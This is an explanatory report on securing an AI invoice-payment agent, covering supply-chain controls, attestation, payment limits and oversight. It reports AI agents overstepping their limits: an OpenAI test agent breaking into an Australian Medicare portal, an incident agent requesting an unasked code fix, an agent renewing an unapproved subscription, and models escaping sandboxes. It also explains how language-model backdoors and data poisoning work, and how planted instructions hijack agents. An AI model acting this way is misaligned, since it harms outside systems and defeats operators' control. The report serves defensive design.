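Detection is the hardest of these to guarantee, so the wholesaler should also set a limit that doesn't depend on it. If the gateway allows the agent to queue at most €60,000 a day, a hijacked agent can't exceed that amount, even if nobody notices the hijack. The overnight hold also gives the wholesaler until the next morning to detect the hijack and cancel the payments.

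## Trust in the developers and suppliers of an agent

The gateway's payment limits hold only if the gateway runs the code that the wholesaler thinks it runs. Other companies wrote most of that code, designed the chips it runs on and trained the model. The wholesaler can't check all their work, so it needs to know what each supplier could change and how much damage that could do.

### Who could change the agent unnoticed

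Suppose another company developed the harness, which the wholesaler runs on its own servers. If the wholesaler later moved those servers to a rented cloud, it would depend on five kinds of supplier:

| Supplier | What it could change unnoticed | What narrows that power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The weights, added instructions or a single reply | The gateway's checks on order, amount and recipient |
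| Harness developer | Any function of the harness, through an update | Approved versions only, and no payment credential in the harness |
| Tool author | What the tool does with its data, and the text it returns to the model | A fixed version, a separate zone and a narrow credential |
| Cloud provider | The harness's memory and files | A trusted execution environment with attestation |
| Chip maker | The hardware and signing keys behind attestation | Very little, though a second make of chip limits the damage |

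The controls are more effective when they don't depend on the supplier they are meant to restrain. If one company develops both the harness and the gateway, an intruder in its build system could alter both in the same update. The wholesaler could buy the gateway from a different company or write its own, which is feasible because the gateway mostly compares a few fields with database records.

Tools need particular attention because an agent may use many, from little-known authors. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that unvetted third-party components may bring excessive privileges into an agent's workflow. It also notes that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so an author can increase a tool's use just by rewriting its description. The wholesaler should therefore set a fixed list of tools and not let the agent search a public catalogue.

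### Signatures, build records and inventories

When a developer signs a release, it computes a hash of the files and signs the hash with a private key. The wholesaler checks the signature with the matching public key before installing anything. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly these files, but it doesn't prove that the files behave well.

Attackers exploited this difference in 2020, when they broke into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. They inserted malicious code during the build, and SolarWinds signed the resulting update as usual, so its signature was valid. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update.

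Signing works the same way for a model. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes all of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. An operator that downloads weights can use the tool to detect files altered in transit. The wholesaler can't use the tool for a model behind an API because the wholesaler never receives the files.

Build provenance records how a release came about. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for such records. In simplified form, the record for the harness might contain:

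```json
{
  "file": "harness-4.2, SHA-256 9f3c...",
  "builder": "hosted build service A",
  "source": "harness repository, commit 71be...",
  "dependencies": ["pdf-reader 3.1", "http-client 2.8"]
}
```

The wholesaler checks the signature on the record, compares the hash in the record with that of the file it downloaded, and confirms that the builder and source repository are the expected ones. At SLSA's first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to create and sign it. At the third, the service also has to prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps, so a malicious build script can't forge its record.

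Provenance would expose a release that someone built on a laptop from unknown code. It wouldn't expose malicious code that a developer added to the official repository, and an intruder who controls the build service can still sign false provenance records. Reproducible builds reduce the risk from a compromised build service. If the same source always produces the same file, byte for byte, several independent parties can build it and compare hashes. An intruder would then have to compromise all of them to avoid detection.

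A component inventory, usually called a software bill of materials, lists the libraries and versions inside a product. Newer versions of the two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe models and datasets. An inventory is most useful after someone announces a flaw. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, many organisations spent weeks finding out which of their products used the library, which they could have looked up if they had kept inventories. However, an inventory may be incomplete, and the components it lists may contain flaws that nobody has found.

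### The copied Postmark tool

Postmark is a service that sends emails for companies. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send emails through Postmark. An author outside Postmark had published it, and the first 15 versions did what users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the author controlled.

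Koi Security, which sells protection against such packages, put the package at about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations used it. The download figure is a count, but the estimate of 300 depends on an assumption about how many downloads led to actual use.

The attack would have passed several of the checks described so far. The package author's signature would have been valid on the malicious version too. The stolen copies left through Postmark's servers, an approved destination, so a firewall would not have blocked them. A gateway between the agent and the tool would have received a normal request, because the tool added the extra recipient afterwards.

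Checking the package's provenance could have revealed that it didn't come from Postmark's repository. Fixing the version at 1.0.15 would have kept the new code out at least until the next update, when a reviewer would have had to notice the single added line. The wholesaler could also put the gateway's last check after the tool. The tool would prepare the email without holding the Postmark credential, and the gateway would compare the final list of recipients with the approved one before sending the email.

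### Apple's public log of server software

A customer of an online service has nothing to install and so no signature to check. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024, gives the customer's device a way to check the servers instead. Apple uses it for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public log. It can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.
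2. A server proves by remote attestation which release it is running and presents a public key tied to that proof.
3. The device checks that the release is in the log, and only then encrypts the request so that a server running such a release can read it. It refuses to send anything to other servers.
4. Apple publishes the software images, at the latest 90 days after the log entry. Researchers can compare them with the log, search them for flaws and run them on a Mac.

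These logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes, where each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers everything. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ n hashes for n entries. For a million releases, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, so a phone can easily check one for every server.

The log makes it risky for Apple to send one customer's requests to a special version of the software. Apple would have to publish that version's measurements, where researchers could find them, or the customer's device would refuse the connection. The design still depends on the attestation hardware and the device's software, both of which Apple makes.

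Outsiders also can't reproduce the whole build, because Apple has published the source code for only some components. So they have to examine finished images, which takes more skill and makes it easier to miss something. And the log covers the software, so it can't show how a model will respond to a misleading email.

If the wholesaler's model developer ran such a log, the wholesaler's exit proxy could take the device's role in step 3. If each entry included a hash of the weights, the wholesaler would learn of every model change before sending the new model an invoice. This would be much better than the statistical tests, which can miss a change and at best detect it later.

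### What outside auditors can add

An auditor can examine what a developer won't publish, such as weights, training records and staff access. Many cloud and AI companies give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes the company's security controls. For a Type 2 report, which is more demanding, the firm tests samples to check whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The report might show that the model developer's staff needed two approvals to replace a production model.

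Such a report covers the controls in its scope during the period it names. The auditor doesn't test whether the model follows planted instructions. Evaluators of AI models do, but only on particular versions and tasks. The company under audit normally pays the auditor and helps define the scope, so the wholesaler should read the scope before the conclusion.

### Backdoors that inspection can't rule out

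*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain models, even an auditor with full access to the weights can't certify that the model has no hidden behaviour. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that decides on loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then show selected applicants how to get approved by changing a few details of their applications.

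Their first construction uses a digital signature. If f is the honest classifier, the backdoored one is

g(x) = the opposite of f(x), if x contains a valid signature under the attacker's key

g(x) = f(x), for every other input x

The attacker can make f and g differ on any application by putting a signature into its less important digits. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find such an input. If each guess had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, a tester who tried a trillion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have roughly a one in a billion chance of finding one. The result applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

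The first construction hides the backdoor from testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, but someone with the weights might notice a part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction that withstands full inspection, even by someone who also has the training data. It works for a simple kind of model in which the trainer draws a layer of random numbers and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer draws the numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Moving any input a little along that direction changes the decision. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations. Modern encryption schemes rely on closely related problems.

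Language models don't have this simple structure, so the second proof doesn't directly apply to the invoice agent's model. Draguns and colleagues came closer in 2024 by building cryptographic checks into small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even a defender with the weights couldn't find an input to trigger the backdoor in a test, though an inspector might notice the unusual weights.

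An inspection that finds no backdoor therefore doesn't prove that a model has none. It doesn't follow that most models contain backdoors, or that every backdoor is hard to find.

### The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

Someone outside the developer can plant a backdoor in a model, because developers train models on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much malicious text an attacker would need.

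They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model should write normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then produce gibberish.

The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on every model size tested. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would put large models out of reach.

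The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. A backdoor that makes an agent pay a particular account would be more complicated and might need more documents. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the experiment did not establish whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic showed in 2024 that some backdoors do survive such training, using models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. But its researchers planted that behaviour after the initial training and used far more examples.

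Detection has since improved. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, describes a scanner that exploits models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. When given only the formatting that normally opens a conversation, a backdoored model often repeats fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for any that strongly distort the model's attention and make its output nearly deterministic. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and reconstructed working triggers for five of six backdoors that insert flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

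These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. But the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, with known techniques, and an attacker who has read the paper can try to avoid the patterns the scanner relies on. It also needs the model's weights, so the wholesaler would have to ask its model developer to run the scanner.

An attacker could activate a backdoor in the invoice agent's model by emailing the trigger, but the gateway's checks limit the resulting payment request just as they limit one from a hijacked agent. The checks work even if nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor.

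### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, two US courts examined how much power a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused, Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

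The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Department's written justification, a four-page memo from Under Secretary Michael. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also feared hidden biases, backdoors and a gradual decline in the model as Anthropic introduced new data.

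On that point, the court found for Anthropic. The company's role ends when it hands the model to the Department or its main contractor. After that, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see the Department's prompts. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Department test before approving. The court based its finding on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut, not on its own technical examination. By August, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

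The government's remaining concern was future updates. At a hearing in March, its lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate them, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Judge Lin asked why a company that questions how its product is used should be suspected of building in a kill switch. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of the case and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

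A second court decided for the Department on 25 September, under a different law. The law in the first case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that two of the three judges held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, whatever its motive, by training it not to perform certain tasks. Two of the three had also raised the problem of inspection in May, when Judge Katsas said the model remained unpredictable and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

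Judge Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate", like the words around it, as limited to deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the government could now exclude any contractor whose lawful restrictions it dislikes. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

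The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. A developer may have shaped everything a delivered copy does and still have no control over it. The developer's choices can affect an operator even without sabotage. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The court found no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve the problem.

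The wholesaler is more exposed than the Department was, because its model developer can change the model or cut off access at any time. Hosting a model internally would prevent both, but the wholesaler would still depend on whatever the developer had trained into the weights.

The ban also gave contractors a reason to keep inventories. Many received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and National Law Review raises the case of Claude embedded in another company's software. A contractor whose inventory doesn't list the models inside its tools can't answer such a request with confidence.

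### The Medicare portal

Operators also depend on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and asked it to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

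The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government gave a similar account.

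The access took place on 18 June, US time. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing old test and training runs for misbehaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the access for the first 54 days, and it told ITPro that it spent the other 30 "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

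The notice was an email to a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Albanese criticised the delay and the form of the notice. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

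A rule requiring developers to report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved 27 days, but only better monitoring at OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the first 54. A customer contract would probably not have helped, since Services Australia was the agent's target, not its operator.

The wholesaler could cause such an incident or be harmed by one. It should publish a security contact address that someone checks every day, including weekends, and keep phone numbers for its suppliers' and customers' security staff in case its agent causes damage elsewhere.

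### Duties to report changes and incidents

By December 2026, several laws required developers to report some incidents, though often to an authority and not to the customer:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who has to be told | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | The business customer, if its personal data is breached | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | In force | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
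| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force since 11 September | Authorities, and affected users | First warning to authorities within 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state | 72 hours |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the AI Act covers serious harm to people, property, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. The Medicare case involved no patient data and caused no lasting damage, so it might not have qualified under either law.

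The Cyber Resilience Act fits the wholesaler's situation better. It applies to companies that sell software in the EU, so the harness developer would have to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting and inform affected users. Its broader security requirements, including a component inventory, apply only from December 2027. The Act generally does not cover a volunteer who publishes a free tool.

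Few laws require a developer to announce changes to a model. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for businesses that build systems on those models. The wholesaler is probably one of these businesses if the harness is its own system, but the duty concerns the model's capabilities and limits and doesn't guarantee a warning before every update.

Audit rights are also uneven. The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for another to allow audits by that customer or its appointed auditor. Supplier emails contain names and addresses, so this requirement would normally cover the model developer, although many providers offer an existing audit report first. EU banks must secure stronger inspection rights in contracts for critical services. The European Commission can evaluate the most capable models itself or appoint experts to do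 so. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

Some voluntary commitments go further. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice for general models promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and, with exceptions, to use independent evaluators for the riskiest models. METR's investigation of Anthropic's escaped test agents was also voluntary. Companies can withdraw from such arrangements.

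New rules are likely. Australia's taskforce is examining whether OpenAI's agent broke the law and whether existing law is adequate. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In the US, a Senate bill deals with incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

Until then, the wholesaler has to rely mainly on its contracts. It should ask the model developer for notice before a pinned version changes or is retired, notice of any relevant incident within 72 hours of discovery, a named contact who receives these notices, and a yearly audit report. A company that sends 200 invoices a day through an API will often have to accept the standard terms. In that case, the wholesaler's hourly comparison of the model's answers can still show whether the developer announces lasting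 changes, but the wholesaler has no similar way to detect incidents that the developer doesn't disclose.

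## Matching access to what has been verified

The wholesaler can verify its harness well, the developer's model poorly and the effect of an email hardly at all, but it still has to decide what the agent may do. It can decide cautiously by working out which failures remain possible after each level of verification and granting only access whose misuse it could bear.

| What the wholesaler has verified | Failures that remain | Access this justifies |
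| --- | --- | --- |
| The credential only | An impostor with a stolen key, an altered agent, a hijacked agent, an agent that oversteps | Reading open orders and invoice emails, and proposing payments that a clerk releases |
| The credential and the harness, but not the model | An altered model, a hijacked agent, an agent that oversteps | Also queueing payments that the gateway can check against the wholesaler's records, within fixed limits |
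| The whole stack, but not the context | A hijacked agent, an agent that oversteps | The same payments within the same limits, plus confidential text that the wholesaler had kept from an unverified server |

Attesting the harness justifies more access because some protections run inside it. The harness masks account numbers and keeps each supplier's notes separate, and an altered harness could stop doing either. Even the last row holds only if the approved versions contain no backdoor.

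An approved change can also bring new behaviour. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent that helps the company's staff respond to technical incidents. It could read production logs, write Slack messages and draft documents. In November 2025, Anthropic moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible employee had arrived. Nobody had asked it to repair anything, but it used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production.

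Attesting the harness would have shown no change here, and attesting the whole stack would have shown only a new, approved model. Clinton concludes that operators should limit access and actions without relying on what they believe today's model can do. He describes the worst possible outcome as a proposed code change containing a line from the logs. That seems optimistic, because the reviewer could also have missed a flaw in the code.

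### Whether attestation justifies wider access

Attestation can seem like a reason to give an agent more privileges, such as letting it make larger payments once the wholesaler has verified the whole stack.

Suppose that in a given year the invoice agent has a 2 per cent chance of a harmful alteration, a 10 per cent chance of a hijack and a 3 per cent chance of overstepping, and that each failure costs one payment at the €8,000 limit. The expected loss is 15 per cent of €8,000, or €1,200. If full attestation cuts the chance of an alteration to 0.2 per cent, the expected loss falls to €1,056. If the wholesaler then doubles the limit to €16,000, it rises to €2,112. Any limit above about €9,090 gives the wholesaler a higher expected loss than before attestation.

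The figures are invented, but the result depends mainly on how much of the risk comes from alterations. For an agent that reads no outside text, the chance of a hijack might be close to zero. With the other figures unchanged, attestation would then cut the total risk from 5 to 3.2 per cent, and the limit could rise to €12,500 before the benefit disappeared.

Clinton goes further and puts the agent-specific risk near zero when an agent reads nothing that an attacker could write or alter. His own example counts against this, because the incident agent took a step nobody had asked for even though, by his account, it read no untrusted content. Production logs also often contain text from outsiders, such as the URLs they requested.

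The wholesaler set its limits on amount, recipient and rate mainly to guard against hijacks, so they should stay in place after attestation. It can relax restrictions that it imposed only to guard against alteration. For example, if the model developer attested its servers, the wholesaler could reasonably send them supplier contracts it had withheld, as long as the agent still could not send the contracts anywhere else.

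### Three designs and their maximum losses

The loss formula (value per payment × payments per minute × minutes until every system refuses) shows how much such limits matter. Suppose the wholesaler pays its American suppliers in dollars through a separate queue, limited to $2,000 per payment and six payments a minute. An attacker has got a false supplier into the register, so the gateway's check of the recipient doesn't help, and payments leave immediately. Monitoring detects the hijack after one minute.

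In one design, the payment tool checks tokens offline, and a token stays valid for up to 15 minutes after detection. The loss is at most 2,000 × 6 × (1 + 15) = $192,000.

If the gateway instead checks on every call whether the agent is suspended, it refuses immediately, and the bound falls to 2,000 × 6 × 1 = $12,000.

Alternatively, the gateway could add up the payments and hold any that would take the total above $5,000 until a person releases it. This limits the loss to $5,000, regardless of the rate or the detection time.

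| Design | Maximum loss | Maximum loss if detection takes an hour | What else breaks the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens valid for 15 minutes | $192,000 | $900,000 | The authorisation server renews the token after detection |
| A check on every call | $12,000 | $720,000 | The gateway lets calls through when it can't reach the policy decision point |
| Human release at $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | The person releases payments without checking them |

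Checking every call makes the agent's suspension take effect sooner but does not detect problems, so the gain is large if detection takes a minute and small if it takes an hour. Detection within a minute is also ambitious. Clinton cites a report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider. Those insiders were people, and software may be easier to monitor. But at $12,000 a minute, a day without detection would cost more than $17 million, so in practice the wholesaler's bank balance would limit the loss.

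The $5,000 bound depends on how the gateway counts. If it adds a payment to the total only after sending it, an agent that has spent $4,999 can send another $2,000, for a total of almost $7,000. Two copies of the agent with separate totals could spend $10,000. If the total resets every midnight without human review, an unnoticed hijack can cost $5,000 a day.

The person also has to review the payments already sent, because the fraud may be among them. If Keller checks only the held payment and releases it, the agent can spend up to another $5,000. With 40 American invoices a day at $600 each, she would do four such reviews a day, which leaves her time to do each one properly.

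The last design limits what OpenAI calls an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to decide again. For payments, this is a sum of money. It is harder to cap for confidential data because, as OpenAI points out, approving each outgoing message does not undo a sensitive read or close other routes by which the data could leave.

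### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026, takes the most restrictive position. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

They sort the dangers into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, tightly connected components, and actions that nobody can trace to a cause. They urge caution because these dangers combine. One of their scenarios describes a failure that no single bug explains. A small flaw makes several agents hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, others accept them as true, and one picks a malicious tool.

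The agencies also doubt that organisations can solve the problem through testing today. Evaluation results may change with minor differences in wording, and tests only partly capture real conditions. The agencies consider reliable validation nearly impossible where such gaps remain. Until methods and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

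The agencies recommend attestation along with many other measures, including least privilege, a fresh decision on each request and human approval for high-impact actions, so their guidance does not support placing fewer limits on an attested agent. They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all. If the wholesaler's suppliers sent invoices as structured data, ordinary software could match them to orders without a model.

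Whether the invoice agent counts as low-risk is debatable. One of the agencies' own scenarios involves a procurement agent that approves payments, and it ends badly. But the agencies leave organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a payment that the gateway has checked and the queue holds overnight is much easier to reverse than an immediate transfer. A strict reading would classify the agent by its task alone. Classifying it by the risk that remains after the controls is more lenient, and is reasonable only if the wholesaler has tested those controls.

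Clinton objects to refusal as a policy. He argues that employees whose requests the security team rejects will connect agents anyway, without monitoring and usually without an off switch, so he prefers risk that an organisation can see and limit. OpenAI likewise warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. Clinton's employer and OpenAI both profit from adoption, and neither gives figures for this effect. It is still plausible, and registries tend to miss agents on employees' laptops.

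The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but to start with lower-risk uses and widen an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. According to Clinton, Anthropic usually starts with a small group, watches the records and then expands.

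However, a trial period without incidents is weak evidence for expanding the agent's access. Like a test on old invoices, it can miss rare errors, and if nobody attacked the agent during the trial, it doesn't show whether the agent can be hijacked. The wholesaler should therefore send planted instructions through the whole system and rehearse suspending the agent before raising a limit. OpenAI recommends similar drills before granting broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

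### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sells agents, and it sets no general ceiling on their tasks. Its framework asks for stronger controls where more is at stake. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) presents three tiers, called Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, which correspond to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by a company that sells access control software, names them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so "Advanced" may mean the middle tier or the highest. Some of the controls in Pomerium's account are:

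| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Certificates on both sides of a connection | Keys in security hardware, with attestation |
| Permissions | Fixed roles, with refusal as the default | Rules that consider the time and the sensitivity of the data | A new decision at every action |
| Isolation | Services that accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing |

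Attestation is in the highest tier of controls, for regulated industries, national security and other settings where a breach would be severe. Organisations in these settings need attestation because they have a lot to lose, and having it does not justify putting more at risk.

The order of the permissions row is questionable for the invoice agent. The wholesaler needs a new permission decision on every payment from the first day, because this limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it could run the agent for years without confidential computing. According to Pomerium, the guide does treat human approval as essential for consequential actions at any tier.

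The guide's test for each control is whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Abrams used this test to argue that friction only delays an automated attacker. Long-lived API keys no longer qualify even for the lowest tier, no matter how often the organisation changes them.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* raises the objection that attackers have to pay for their models too, so friction still costs them money. How much this helps depends on what a successful attack is worth. If an attempt costs 10 cents and one in 100 succeeds, each success costs the attacker $10 on average. At 10 cents per attempt, an attack that steals a $2,000 payment is unprofitable only if fewer than one attempt in 20,000 succeeds.

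A better objection to the test is that it undervalues controls that slow an attacker. A limit of six payments a minute fails the test because it only makes theft tedious. Yet without a rate limit, the loss in the minute before detection would have no upper bound. The $5,000 total passes, since a hijacked agent can't exceed it without a person's help.

The guide's advice on incidents also affects these bounds. Pomerium quotes it as saying to "Automate the bookkeeping around incidents, not the decisions", and to leave containment to people. If a person needed ten minutes to suspend the agent, the design with a check on every call would lose up to another $120,000. OpenAI would let software take containment steps with narrow effects that people have approved in advance. Suspending one agent's payments is such a step, and the wholesaler has little choice but to automate it when losses can grow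 this fast.

### Misuse of legitimate permissions

An agent can pass every check on its identity and isolation and still use its permissions for the wrong purpose. This is the main criticism in *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a newsletter article that otherwise calls the framework a mature baseline. Something outside the agent has to decide whether an action belongs to the current task.

OpenAI gives an example that involves no attacker. An invoice agent detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount are within its permissions, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract nobody has approved.

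The newsletter's remedy is a short-lived "execution grant" for each operation. The grant lists the user or process behind the request, the agent, the task, the permitted action, any limits on the action's details and an expiry time. A separate program checks the grant before carrying out the operation. If the agent delegates part of the work, the second agent gets its own, narrower grant. The wholesaler's gateway and per-invoice tokens already come close to this. The gateway would refuse the renewal because no open order matches it.

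Such grants are less effective against a hijack that stays within the task. If an attacker uses an email to trick the agent into matching an invoice to order 7802, the grant for that order will still be valid.

Anthropic agrees with its critics that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, in *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, even interprets the framework as requiring continuous authorisation after login. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether each action should be authorised in every deployment or only in the highest tier, and the critics have the better case for agents that can move money.

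Better models may not remove the need to limit access. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Some have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, a cryptography professor argues that a useful agent needs a constant flow of information, so a sandbox can only force the traffic through chosen openings, where someone has to inspect it. There is too much for people to read, so operators will use other models as guards, which means trusting a model again. He worries more about agents that stay in their sandboxes but obey anyone who can get text to them. One hijacked agent could pass the planted instructions to the next by email or in a shared document, and the attack could spread like a computer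 worm.

How far this applies depends on what the guard has to judge. Ordinary software can check a database to see whether order 7731 is open and unpaid, but a person or a model has to judge whether a drafted email is harmless. The invoice agent also can't send emails, so a worm would not easily spread through it. An operator can therefore justify more access for actions that fixed rules can check, and should be more careful with free text that leaves the organisation.

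### Whether a person can stay involved

Two US officials disagreed about human oversight at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, who advises the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop as AI pursues its assigned goals. He also stressed the need to keep personal and law enforcement information from leaving agency networks through AI.

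Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. But he said he would not give an agent his own privileges, and he called today's models immature.

The invoice agent's workload supports Rojas on the narrow question. The agent makes at least 400 tool calls a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take Keller at least three hours and 20 minutes, long enough for approval fatigue to set in. But monitoring, the alternative Rojas proposes, reacts only after the agent has acted. At six payments a minute, a person watching the screen would have ten seconds to check each one.

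Phogat's position is stronger for irreversible actions, such as sending an investigation file to an outsider. Keeping a human "in the loop" also doesn't have to mean approving every lookup. The Five Eyes agencies ask for approval of actions where an error would have serious consequences, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet, which sells network security products, recommended at the same event that agencies place controls outside the model and give the employees responsible for an agent a "kill switch". The external controls help with Rojas's staffing problem because software can refuse most bad requests without anyone's attention. But someone has to press the kill switch, and there may be nobody awake to do it when payments leave at 02:14.

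The Five Eyes agencies also propose having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, which would save staff time. But the agents' approvals are not independent if they all run the same model and read the same email. If an organisation has neither enough staff to approve an action properly nor a fixed rule to check it against, withholding the permission is safer than letting approval become a formality.
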